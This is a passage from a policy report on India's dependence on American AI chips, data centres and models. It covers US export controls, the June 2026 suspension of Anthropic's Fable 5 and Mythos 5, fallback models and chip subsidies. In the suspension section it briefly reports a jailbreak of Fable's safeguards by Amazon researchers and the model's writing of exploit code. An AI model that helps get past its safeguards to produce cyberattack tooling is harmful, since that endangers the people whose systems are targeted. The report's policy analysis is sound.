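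The text then stayed in the regulations for 18 months, so Indian buyers had to trust that officials would continue to ignore it. The administration formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That largely answers Bhandari's worry that the repeal was incomplete, though not the worry that a later administration could write a similar rule. The IndiaAI pool alone is now close to the size of the old cap, so a new cap at the same level would hurt India much more than it would have in 2025.

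### What licence does an Indian buyer need now?

Exporters usually don't need a U.S. licence to send advanced chips to India. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to three groups of countries, which include China, Russia and much of the Middle East, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. India is on neither list. But whether a sale needs a licence can also depend on who owns the buyer and what the buyer does with the chips.

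| Transaction | American licence in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An Indian company buys GPUs for ordinary Indian customers | Normally none |
| An American cloud company sends GPUs to its own Indian centre | Normally none |
| The Indian subsidiary of a Chinese company buys GPUs | Required |
| An Indian centre buys GPUs to rent a large amount of compute to Chinese companies | Required |
| An Indian company resells its GPUs to a Malaysian one | Normally required |
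| The buyer is on a restricted list, or plans a prohibited use such as weapons proliferation | Required, or the sale is illegal |

The rule on Chinese subsidiaries dates from November 2023. Exporters had asked whether it still applied after the diffusion rule was withdrawn, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on May 31 that it did. The license requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by registering a subsidiary in Mumbai.

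### Can an Indian data centre rent GPUs to a Chinese company?

It can rent out a small number of GPUs without an American licence, but not a large cluster. Until November, American controls mostly applied to the physical chip, so a Chinese AI lab that could not import a GPU could rent one in another country and use it over the internet. The November rule targets this practice.

According to its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Indian officials who want warning of the next change may therefore need contacts outside the bureau.

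A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so it takes roughly 760 H100s to reach the threshold, or fewer than half as many of Nvidia's newer B200s.

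Suppose an Indian company has 2,000 H100s and rents 500 to the Singapore office of a Chinese lab. Those 500 chips total about 7.9 million units of processing performance, which is below the threshold. If the lab rents 1,000 instead, the total is 15.8 million, which is above it. The threshold applies even though the customer is in Singapore and the chips never leave India.

The company cannot avoid the rule by dividing the work between two sites that operate as one system, or by showing that it bought the chips before November for a different purpose. Morrison Foerster explains that the control also applies when the owner later changes how it uses the chips, whether or not that owner took part in the original sale. Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they could "face future export restrictions".

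The law firm thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legality of past arrangements are open to dispute. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, and the threshold is an obvious subject for them. Few Indian companies would want to test the law in court, though, because they need the next shipment of chips more than they need one customer. Sellers are already warning GPU rental companies about Chinese customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026).

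The rule hurts India's plan to sell spare GPU time abroad. Three weeks before the rule appeared, Rhodium Group predicted that Chinese developers, who are short of compute, would be keen to rent India's excess capacity if U.S. law allowed it. Indian suppliers now have to find other customers and check who ultimately owns each one.

But the rule could also help Indian data centres, because a company that planned a centre in Malaysia may now prefer a country where it needs no licence. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation said that Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia faced curbs because they had served as routes for diverting chips, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) saw an opening for Reliance, Adani and Tata, which are all working on large AI projects.

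That advantage would last only as long as India itself avoided a reputation for diversion. Non-American companies are the most likely to move to India, since American cloud companies are largely exempt from the new licences.

### American data centres: pledges and construction

American companies have promised far more than they have visibly begun to build. Jaishankar and Bean described the main projects in June 2026 and reported that builders had broken ground on one of them.

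| Company | Sum announced | Plan | Construction reported by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $15 billion | A gigawatt-scale AI centre in Visakhapatnam | Ground broken |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion over four years, after an earlier $3 billion | Cloud and AI infrastructure, including a large centre in Hyderabad | No start date given |
| Amazon | $35 billion by 2030, on top of a broader $40 billion | AI infrastructure | No new site named |
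| Meta, with Reliance | No sum given | A 186-megawatt centre in Gujarat | Partnership announced |

The three sums total $67.5 billion. The companies could still change them, since they will spend most of the money over several years and none has published a binding schedule. Google's project is the most convincing because it has broken ground. Its one-gigawatt centre would increase India's present data centre capacity by almost two-thirds.

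Indian companies have pledged even more. Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. Tata Consultancy Services plans a one-gigawatt centre with OpenAI. Rhodium Group counts more than $300 billion of commitments in a year and expects India's capacity to at least triple over the next three years.

Indian ownership of a data centre does not guarantee Indian control of the computing power inside it. If Reliance owned a building, but Meta owned the servers and only Meta's engineers had the passwords, Reliance could turn off the electricity but could not give an Indian hospital any time on the GPUs. The useful figure would be the number of GPUs that Indian organisations both own and operate, but no official statistics appear to give it.

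### Why companies build in India, and what slows them down

The 2026 budget gave foreign cloud companies a long tax exemption when they use Indian data centres. Jaishankar and Bean put it at 21 years and Rhodium Group at 20. Without the exemption, if an American company used a data centre in Hyderabad to serve a German bank, Indian tax officials could argue that the company earned part of its profit in India.

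States add their own incentives, such as cheap land, subsidies and lower electricity charges. Building costs about $7 per watt of capacity, among the lowest in the world, according to Singh and colleagues.

The exemption helps attract data centres, but it rewards companies for serving customers abroad. Rhodium Group expects India's data centres to serve mainly foreign customers because domestic demand is weak. India would then supply the land, power and water for computing power that its own researchers seldom use. Rhodium considers the national exemption fairly secure but expects some states to revise their incentives when data centres create fewer jobs than politicians promised.

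India has plenty of new solar power but cannot always move it to where people need it. Between April and June 2026, the grid could not carry 11 percent of the country's solar output. That was more than 8,100 gigawatt-hours, almost enough to run a one-gigawatt data centre for a year. But data centres also run at night, so an operator using solar power would need batteries or another source of electricity.

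India lost 16.6 percent of its electricity in transmission and distribution in the year to March 2024, compared with 6 to 8 percent worldwide. Data centre operators often run diesel generators when the grid fails. By 2030, data centres could use about 3 percent of India's electricity, up from less than 1 percent. If the government doesn't plan their grid connections, other customers may pay for them through higher bills.

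**Water.** Most Indian data centres are in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai, which are all short of water. Singh and colleagues give one estimate of 25.5 million litres a year per megawatt, or about 70 million litres a day for a one-gigawatt centre. They also give a national total of 150 billion litres for 2025, which is roughly four times what the per-megawatt estimate implies and may include water used by power stations. The effect depends on the site, because a centre that uses treated sewage or seawater takes much less water from its neighbours than one that pumps groundwater.

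India has no binding national data centre policy. MeitY drafted one in 2020 but never put it into force, and has not published the draft it circulated in 2025. Only five of 15 state policies have explicit sustainability provisions, according to Systemiq's *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026). These gaps make early projects easier to approve but leave them exposed to sudden new rules if a city runs out of water.

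### One shipment of AI servers

Suppose a data centre company in Chennai orders 125 servers with eight GPUs each, for a total of 1,000 GPUs.

The manufacturer first has to get the GPUs and their memory, which are both scarce. The American exporter checks who owns the Chennai company and asks whether it will rent the GPUs to Chinese customers. If the answers are satisfactory, the exporter probably doesn't need a licence.

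Indian paperwork can take longer than American paperwork. Depending on the equipment, the importer may need approvals from the Bureau of Indian Standards, the Directorate General of Foreign Trade and the IT ministry. Jaishankar and Bean report that these approvals can take four or five months. Import duties, and uncertainty about them, can also affect server trays and racks.

When the servers arrive in Chennai, the company still needs a data centre to put them in. A new one can require 30 to 40 approvals, according to Rhodium Group. Many states offer a single office to handle them, but Systemiq found that companies still waited for land, building permits, grid connections and fire safety clearance. Once the building is ready, engineers install the servers, connect them to each other, test them under full load and open them to customers.

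How much the import delay matters depends on how long a GPU stays useful. American data centres often replace GPUs after three to five years. Sahdev thinks a chip is outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. Nvidia has introduced a new main generation roughly every two years, so a chip is the newest available for only about that long.

| Period | Share lost to a four-month wait | Share lost to a five-month wait |
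|---|---|---|
| Two years as the newest generation | 17% | 21% |
| Three years in a leading data centre | 11% | 14% |
| Five years in a leading data centre | 7% | 8% |
| Eight years until scrap | 4% | 5% |

The first two rows matter most to a company that trains large models, because it competes with companies abroad that already have the chips. A college that runs small models can use the same GPU for eight years and will hardly notice the delay.

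If each earned 115 rupees an hour, 1,000 GPUs would bring in about 420 million rupees over five months. The Chennai company doesn't lose all of that, since GPUs don't wear out in a warehouse. But it has to pay interest in the meantime, and it will make up the lost months at the end of the chips' lives, when they are no longer new.

These are also the worst cases. If the company can apply for the approvals while the factory is still building the servers, much of the wait will overlap with production and add no delay. India could recover up to a fifth of a generation's best years without Washington's help, either by letting importers apply as soon as they place an order or by approving each server model once for all importers.

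### Who could switch off what?

No public evidence shows that the U.S. government or Nvidia can remotely disable a GPU in an Indian data centre, but the people who control its accounts, software and electricity can stop it immediately.

| Capacity | Who could stop it at once | What Washington could do |
|---|---|---|
| Servers the Indian government owns and runs | The Indian government | Block replacements, parts and technical support |
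| Pool GPUs that Indian companies own | The supplier | The same |
| Google and Amazon chips in the pool | Google or Amazon, if they still run them | Order the company to end the service |
| American servers in an Indian-owned building | The American company, or the owner of the building | Order the company to end the service |
| American cloud centres | The American company | Order the company to end the service |

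Google and Amazon have mostly rented out their own AI chips through their clouds instead of selling them, so the Indian bidders who offer these chips may be reselling an American service. If they are, this part of the pool is much less independent than the rest.

Indian authorities could also close any building on the list by force or by cutting off its electricity, but they could not make an American company's software run. Being able to close the buildings still gives India some bargaining power. American companies want Indian sites because they are short of capacity at home, and they will have more to lose with each centre they finish.

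The U.S. government might also be able to make installed GPUs harder to use by ordering companies to stop using or servicing them. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security said its new guidance did not require legitimate data centre operators to stop using or servicing their chips, "until further notice". The guidance concerned buyers with Chinese owners, not ordinary Indian ones, but the wording suggests that the bureau thinks it could restrict use and repairs as well as sales. An Indian company that depended on American suppliers would find such an order hard to ignore, although its GPUs would keep working for a while if it ignored the order.

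The largest immediate risk is probably in ordinary cloud services, which get less attention than GPUs. Jaishankar and Bean report that Amazon hosts many parts of India's digital public infrastructure. If the company had to stop serving the Indian government, the damage would spread far beyond AI. A complete cut-off looks very unlikely, because it would destroy an American business worth tens of billions of dollars and scare customers in other countries. An order against a few named customers, or against the newest chips, is much more plausible. The June suspension showed that Washington was willing to interrupt access to models.

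MeitY could reduce some of this guesswork by publishing who owns and operates each group of chips in the pool, and whether the contracts let a foreign company suspend the service. The American companies could also explain what they would do if an American order conflicted with an Indian contract. A written commitment from the U.S. government to give notice before restricting existing customers would also help, although a later government could withdraw it.

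The most useful evidence would come from a test in which an operator disconnected one of the pool's clusters from all foreign networks for a week, allowed no outside technicians, and recorded what failed. Some programs might stop because they could not check a licence abroad, while others might run normally until they needed an update. India could also cut off a copy of an important government service that now runs on an American cloud, and measure how long its engineers took to restore it on Indian-owned servers.

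## The June 2026 suspension of American models

On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone, and most users did not get them back until July 1. The shutdown disrupted little in India because the models were only three days old. The order is still the clearest evidence so far of how quickly Washington can end Indian access to an American model. The only protection India has publicly obtained since then is a spoken assurance.

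### India gains access, then loses it

MeitY had spent nearly two months talking to the Trump administration about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws in software, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors*. The ministry wanted Indian organisations to use the model to protect critical infrastructure. It was negotiating with a government over a private company's product, so Washington probably had some influence over who could use Mythos even before it issued any order.

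Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives organisations that defend important software access to its Mythos model. On June 2, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It did not name the countries, but Business Today (2026) cites a Financial Times list that includes India. According to unnamed sources in Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos*, fewer than ten Indian organisations got access, including some government agencies. Earlier participants had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws, so even a few Indian testers could help many banks and hospitals by checking the software they share.

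A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. The public could use Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against dangerous requests. Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing participants could use it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, when it was almost 3 a.m. on Saturday in India. It took effect immediately and required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside the country, including the company's own staff. ThePrint's *Days after launch, Anthropic flagship AI models pulled off after US order* (2026) described the withdrawal as the first time a leading AI company had taken a public model offline because of the federal government. Anthropic's older models kept working.

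Two weeks later Commerce let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the rest of the order on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to Reuters (*Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, in The Jerusalem Post). Lutnick said the government had made sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). India had no part in setting those terms, although it is Claude's second-largest market.

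### Why the order reached users inside the United States

Exporters usually learn from published rules that they need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security can instead send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it privately that a particular transaction now requires one. The bureau does not have to give advance warning or seek public comment. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

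The order applied inside the United States because American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as a "deemed export". An Indian engineer on a temporary work visa in California was therefore in the same legal position as one in Bengaluru.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, yet applied the order to all foreign nationals. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The bureau has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

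Commerce could respond that customers can learn a lot about a model from its answers. In "distillation", a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein also thinks some answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a tool for cyberattacks. That would be a better justification for controlling those answers than for banning every foreign user. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

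A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. Commerce lifted the order a week later without settling the legal question. Even if the company was right, a lawsuit would do little to help an Indian hospital that had lost access to a model, because courts seldom settle such cases in 18 days.

### A dangerous flaw or a routine one?

Commerce acted after Amazon researchers found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

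In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the jailbreak mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such a minor finding would stop every frontier developer from releasing anything new, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law.

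Anthropic had an interest in that result and ran the tests itself. But it named the models, so others can check its findings, while the government published no evidence. This jailbreak looks minor based on the public evidence.

The government may still have had a reasonable case. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between restricting a model only if it adds to what attackers can already do and restricting any model that has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence assumes that only an added danger counts. An official worried about irreversible harm could answer that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

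Others suspected that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after a dispute over military contracts. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were.

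Washington's motive matters for India's planning. If Washington was mainly punishing one company, an Indian business can protect itself by having a second American supplier. If the concern was what the model could do, Washington could restrict several suppliers at once. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request that same month, which points to the wider risk.

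### What stopped working in India

The order had little immediate effect in India. A Hindu BusinessLine report, *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026), found no direct impact the day after, though the experts it quoted called the order a wake-up call. Few organisations move an important service to a new model within three days, and any that had could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. The order did not name Mythos Preview either, so the Indian organisations in Glasswing could probably keep using it.

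An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have been much worse for India. The country accounts for 5.8 percent of Claude.ai use, according to The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend*. Tata Consultancy Services had just agreed to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees and build products with it for banks, hospitals and governments.

Many Indian software companies use Indian staff to serve American clients. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the clients' American employees could have kept using Fable while the Indian contractors lost it, and some clients might have moved the work to the United States. Indian companies did not face that disadvantage because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. They might in a future suspension, since the law firm Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to identify users who are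 foreign nationals, including those who reach a model through another program.

The political reaction was stronger than the practical effect. Aakrit Vaish, the founder of the Indian investment platform Activate, said the order "completely changes things" for sovereign AI. In *The Anthropic Suspension*, Dilawar Singh (2026), a retired major general, used the order to argue for less dependence on foreign AI, as supporters of self-reliance already had. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, so that future restrictions would do less harm.

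The Reserve Bank of India's Financial Stability Report identifies AI as a new kind of operational risk, as Kulkarni noted in Business Standard in August. Operational risk is the danger of losses when systems, people or suppliers fail. The bank may not have been responding to the suspension, since central banks also worry about attackers using AI. The label is useful because banks already know how to manage such risks. They keep backup power and second data centres, and could prepare for the loss of a model in the same way.

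### What Washington promised

MeitY's Krishnan raised the suspension with American officials at the Pax Silica summit in Washington on June 25. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) quotes him as saying the Americans had explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue". *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (Seth, 2026) quotes him as saying their answer was that access to technology "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and adding, "I think that was an assurance."

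Krishnan's cautious words are the main public evidence for this promise. No American official appears to have repeated the promise in public or put it in writing. Helberg confirmed to ANI that the two governments were holding sensitive talks about models such as Fable, but spoke of a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing them, as The Tribune reported. Such an approach could still mean that India has to wait.

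The promise is also limited to access that India already has, so the United States could keep it and still withhold every new model from India. The American review of new models before release, which Krishnan also mentioned, makes delays in access more likely.

The day after Krishnan spoke, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" in the letter that restored Mythos 5. All the organisations he approved were American, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The letter also covered their foreign employees, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). An Indian engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 before any Indian company could.

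### A brief safety measure, or proof that access can end overnight?

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case that the order was a sensible precaution. On this view, officials who think foreign users could unlock a dangerous ability should stop access first and examine the technical details later. By this reasoning the system worked, because the developer improved its safeguards and users got the model back within three weeks.

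Several later events support that view. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The successor model, Fable 5.1, was generally available from September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Washington does not appear to have issued another such order. Anthropic has continued to expand in India, where in August it announced its third senior appointment of the year.

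But the government still has the power it used to issue the order. Commerce can send a company a private letter, and there is no published standard for which test results would lead to one. The government removed the Biden-era control on model weights in November, but the June letter did not depend on it. In July two members of Congress, one from each party, proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", as DW reported in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A law could give companies a clear procedure, but it would also strengthen the legal basis for the government's power to shut down models.

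Local hosting does not solve the problem either. Anthropic now serves Indian customers from Amazon's data centres in India, according to Lakshmi T (2026) in *Explained*. This keeps data in the country and can make replies faster, but the June order covered foreign nationals wherever the servers were. Local hosting may even strengthen Washington's legal position, because sending a copy of the model's weights to another country fits the ordinary meaning of "export", whereas lawyers disagree about whether answering a question from abroad counts as one.

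The suspension was a short safety measure, but it also showed that access to American models can end overnight. Its short length matters most to users who could wait, such as a programmer who lost a new tool for three weeks. A hospital could not have planned around it, because on June 13 nobody knew how long the order would last.

Delays may be a more common problem than recalls in future. Anthropic has promised the U.S. government earlier access to its most capable models, so officials should identify more of their objections before release. That makes a sudden recall less likely, but it gives the government more opportunities to temporarily restrict a new model to the United States.

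### What India could switch to

The right fallback depends on how much Washington restricts.

| What Washington restricts | What an Indian company could use | What the company would lose |
|---|---|---|
| One new model, as in June | An older model from the same developer | Some ability on the hardest tasks |
| All models from one American developer | Another American developer's model | Time spent testing and adjusting its software |
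| All American frontier models | The best open-weight model, probably a Chinese one, on servers in India | Several months of progress |
| All American frontier models, in a system where India does not trust Chinese ones | An Indian model, or an American open-weight one | More ability, especially in programming and security |

MeitY launched Chariot-1 in late November 2026. Chariot Artificial Intelligence, one of the first four teams that the IndiaAI Mission chose to build Indian models, trained it from scratch in India. Chariot-1 consists of a language model and a program that reads text aloud in English and ten Indian languages.

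Its main advantage is efficiency. Most models split Hindi or Tamil text into far more tokens than English text. Indian scripts often have different characters for the same sound, so Chariot's researchers mapped 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters. As a result, Indian text needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's method, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). A Hindi document that took 1,000 tokens might take 400, which would cost 60 percent less to process at the same price per token.

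The researchers also report that the shared alphabet improves results in Indian languages by 5 to 8 percent for the same compute, and that training three sizes of the model together is 62 percent faster than training them separately. These figures describe Chariot's training methods and do not show how well Chariot-1 performs against Fable or a Chinese model. The ministry should publish that comparison before anyone relies on the model as a fallback.

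Chariot-1 could plausibly replace a foreign model for translation, simple questions about public services, or a telephone line that reads crop advice to farmers. Its smallest version can run on a phone, where no foreign government or cloud company could switch it off. Sarvam's much larger model is a better candidate for summarising long documents. No published results justify using either model in place of Fable for difficult programming, or in place of Mythos for finding security flaws.

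**Open-weight models** are the strongest fallback for demanding work. During the suspension, the AI start-up Lindy moved all of its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, and Chinese models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. Lakshmi T's examples show that some companies can change models within days. A bank with strict testing rules would need longer, so it should test its replacement before an emergency.

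Anthropic's own defence also supports this fallback. If Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable in the Amazon report, an Indian company could use a similar Chinese model for routine checks of its code. However, the flaws were simple, so the result is little evidence of how such a model would handle harder security work.

An Indian company would have to download the model and run it in India, because a Chinese developer could close the company's account as easily as an American developer could. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill 13 Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice the company would want two servers with eight GPUs apiece. Renting them at the IndiaAI pool's average rate of about 140 rupees per H100-hour, before the subsidy, would cost about 1.6 million rupees a month. A large bank could easily afford that as insurance. For small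 clinics that couldn't, MeitY could use some of the pool's idle GPUs to keep one shared standby model running.

**Cyber defence** is the hardest use to replace. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. The closest downloadable substitute in September was probably China's GLM-5.3, which CAISI called the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Indian testers could run it on an isolated network with copies of the software they wanted to check. But attackers can download it too, so Indian defenders would have the same tool as attackers, while American defenders had a better one.

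India could ask for a narrow written exception to cover this gap. When Commerce restored Mythos 5 in June, it attached a list of the organisations that could use the model without a licence. The two governments could agree in advance on a similar list of Indian organisations that would keep their access during a future suspension. It could be short, with the national cyber response team, the main payment operator and a few others, since fewer than ten Indian organisations were in Glasswing in June. Commerce could still cancel the exception, but Anthropic's staff would know immediately whom they could keep serving if another suspension letter arrived.

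## Can India become part of the chip supply chain?

India is already part of the chip supply chain in design and packaging. Its engineers design chips, mostly for foreign companies, and five new plants package and test them. India's first large silicon fab, which Tata is building at Dholera in Gujarat, should start production in 2028, using technology far too old for GPUs. Until then, all the memory chips and processors packaged in India will come from wafers fabricated abroad.

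### How each government supports chipmakers

The U.S. government mainly supports companies that build in the United States. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing grants and a tax credit worth 25 percent of the cost of a new fab. In July 2025, Congress raised the credit to 35 percent for fabs that companies begin building by the end of 2026. A month later, the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion in awards to Intel into a stake of about 10 percent in the company.

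Washington also uses tariffs. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began a national security investigation into imported chips, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips and left open the possibility of a wider tariff. The January tariff has exemptions for American data centres, among others.

Wider tariffs could help or hurt India. Chaudhuri and colleagues thought in 2025 that India would benefit if Washington taxed older types of Chinese chips. But they noted that chips usually enter the United States inside larger products, and that products assembled in Mexico could get better terms under the North American trade agreement. An American server company might therefore choose a Mexican packaging plant over a cheaper Indian one.

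India pays a much larger share of a factory's cost, and pays it sooner. The India Semiconductor Mission began in December 2021 with 760 billion rupees and later offered to pay half the cost of almost any approved chip plant. State governments added more. The mission pays "pari passu", meaning it releases its share as the company spends its own, rather than waiting for the finished factory to earn taxable profits. In Business Today's *India's ISM 2.0 cuts chip subsidies, bets on building a deeper ecosystem* (2026), Danish Faruqui of the consultancy Fab Economics calls such large up-front grants unique, although he compares them to Japan's.

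Micron, the American memory chip company, gets help from both the U.S. and Indian governments. Its CHIPS Act grants, worth up to about $6.4 billion, equal less than 3 percent of the more than $250 billion it plans to invest in the United States through 2035, according to *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (Chen, 2026). The tax credit will therefore probably matter more. India's central government agreed to pay half the cost of Micron's plant in Gujarat, and the state agreed to pay another fifth. India had to offer that much because no company had shown that a modern chip plant could succeed there.

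The Cabinet approved the mission's second phase, Semicon 2.0, in July 2026 with a budget of 1.275 trillion rupees, or roughly $14 billion. The new phase cut the subsidy for every kind of factory and added money for the factories' suppliers.

| What the company builds | Central government's share, phase one | Semicon 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon fab | 50% | 40% |
| Compound-semiconductor or display fab | 50% | 35% |
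| Advanced packaging plant | 50% | 35% |
| Ordinary packaging plant | 50% | 25% |
| Factory for chipmaking equipment or materials | No separate scheme | 30% |
| Research or training project | No separate fund | Up to 75% |

If Tata applied for its Dholera fab today, it could get about 364 billion rupees from the central government instead of 455 billion, assuming the whole cost qualified. The government expects Semicon 2.0 to attract about 4 trillion rupees of investment, according to ThePrint's *Cabinet approves Rs 1.27 lakh crore for Semicon Mission 2.0* (2026). The budget would cover about 32 percent of that, so the estimate looks arithmetically reasonable, but it depends on companies accepting the lower subsidy rates.

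Few companies can apply to build a silicon fab. The India Semiconductor Mission requires an investment of at least 200 billion rupees, capacity for 40,000 wafers a month, and 75 billion rupees of revenue in one of the previous three years. The applicant must also own or license technology that already works in production. These conditions should keep out companies that have land and political connections but cannot make chips.

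Staffing may limit the mission more than money does. Kotasthane (2026), in *Semicon 2.0 Gets the Big Things Right*, points out that one agency now has to manage ten categories of support, including shares in start-ups. Both governments have therefore become part-owners of chip companies, but Washington bought a stake in a very large company, while Indian officials will have to value small design firms, most of which will fail. Kotasthane expects the officials to be overcautious, because Indian auditors tend to treat a loss of public money as a sign of wrongdoing.

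### Design work for American companies

The two countries are most closely integrated in chip design. Micron has engineering centres in Hyderabad and Bengaluru, and its Indian teams have contributed to more than 3,700 patents, inventions and disclosures (Kumar, 2026, *Micron to assemble "hundreds of millions" of memory chips at Sanand*). The dependence is mutual, because an American company that lost its Indian design staff would struggle to finish its next chip on time.

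India owns little of what these engineers produce. The first phase of the mission offered to reimburse Indian design companies to change that, but only 24 start-ups received money, against a goal of 100. Another scheme had more success, giving 105 start-ups and small companies access to expensive design software. These companies are working on chips for products such as drones, surveillance cameras and smart meters, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*, an official Cabinet release. About 68,000 students at 315 universities have trained on similar software.

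Semicon 2.0 offers each start-up as much as 150 million rupees in seed money, then pays it 9 percent of its net sales for five years. An Indian company that sold 1 billion rupees of chips in a year would get 90 million, which it could use to undercut an established foreign supplier. But Kotasthane doubts this will persuade Indian manufacturers to switch, because they buy foreign chips out of trust.

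### One memory chip in Gujarat

Micron's plant at Sanand, near Ahmedabad, cost $2.75 billion, including public money. Construction began in September 2023, and the plant opened on February 28, 2026.

American and Indian engineers share the design work for the memory chips sent to the plant in Sanand, Gujarat. A Micron fab then spends months building the circuits on each silicon wafer. Micron (2026) does not name the fabs that supply Sanand, referring only to its "global manufacturing network". The company makes most of its DRAM, a computer's working memory, in Taiwan and Japan, and its NAND, which stores files, mainly in Singapore. The DRAM wafers that reach Sanand therefore probably come from East Asia.

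The wafer arrives with hundreds of finished but fragile chips on it. Machines at Sanand grind the back of the wafer to thin it, then cut it into separate chips. They attach each chip to a small base, connect the two electrically and seal the chip in plastic. Other machines test the chip at different temperatures and speeds, because a chip that works when cold may fail in a hot laptop. Several chips that pass go onto a circuit board to make a memory module.

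Micron presented its first modules to Dell for laptops made and sold in India. A chip in one of those laptops could have been designed partly in Hyderabad, fabricated in Taiwan, packaged in Gujarat and installed in an Indian factory. Micron now also ships from Sanand to customers in other countries.

Micron's chief executive, Mehrotra, expects the Sanand plant to handle tens of millions of chips in 2026 and hundreds of millions in 2027. In September he said it could already package more memory than India's whole laptop market needs, though phones and data centres also use a lot of memory. The plant does conventional packaging, while Micron plans to do its advanced packaging in the United States. The stacked memory beside the processor in an AI server needs advanced packaging, so the plant will do little to ease India's shortage of AI hardware.

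### Does the plant reduce dependence on East Asia?

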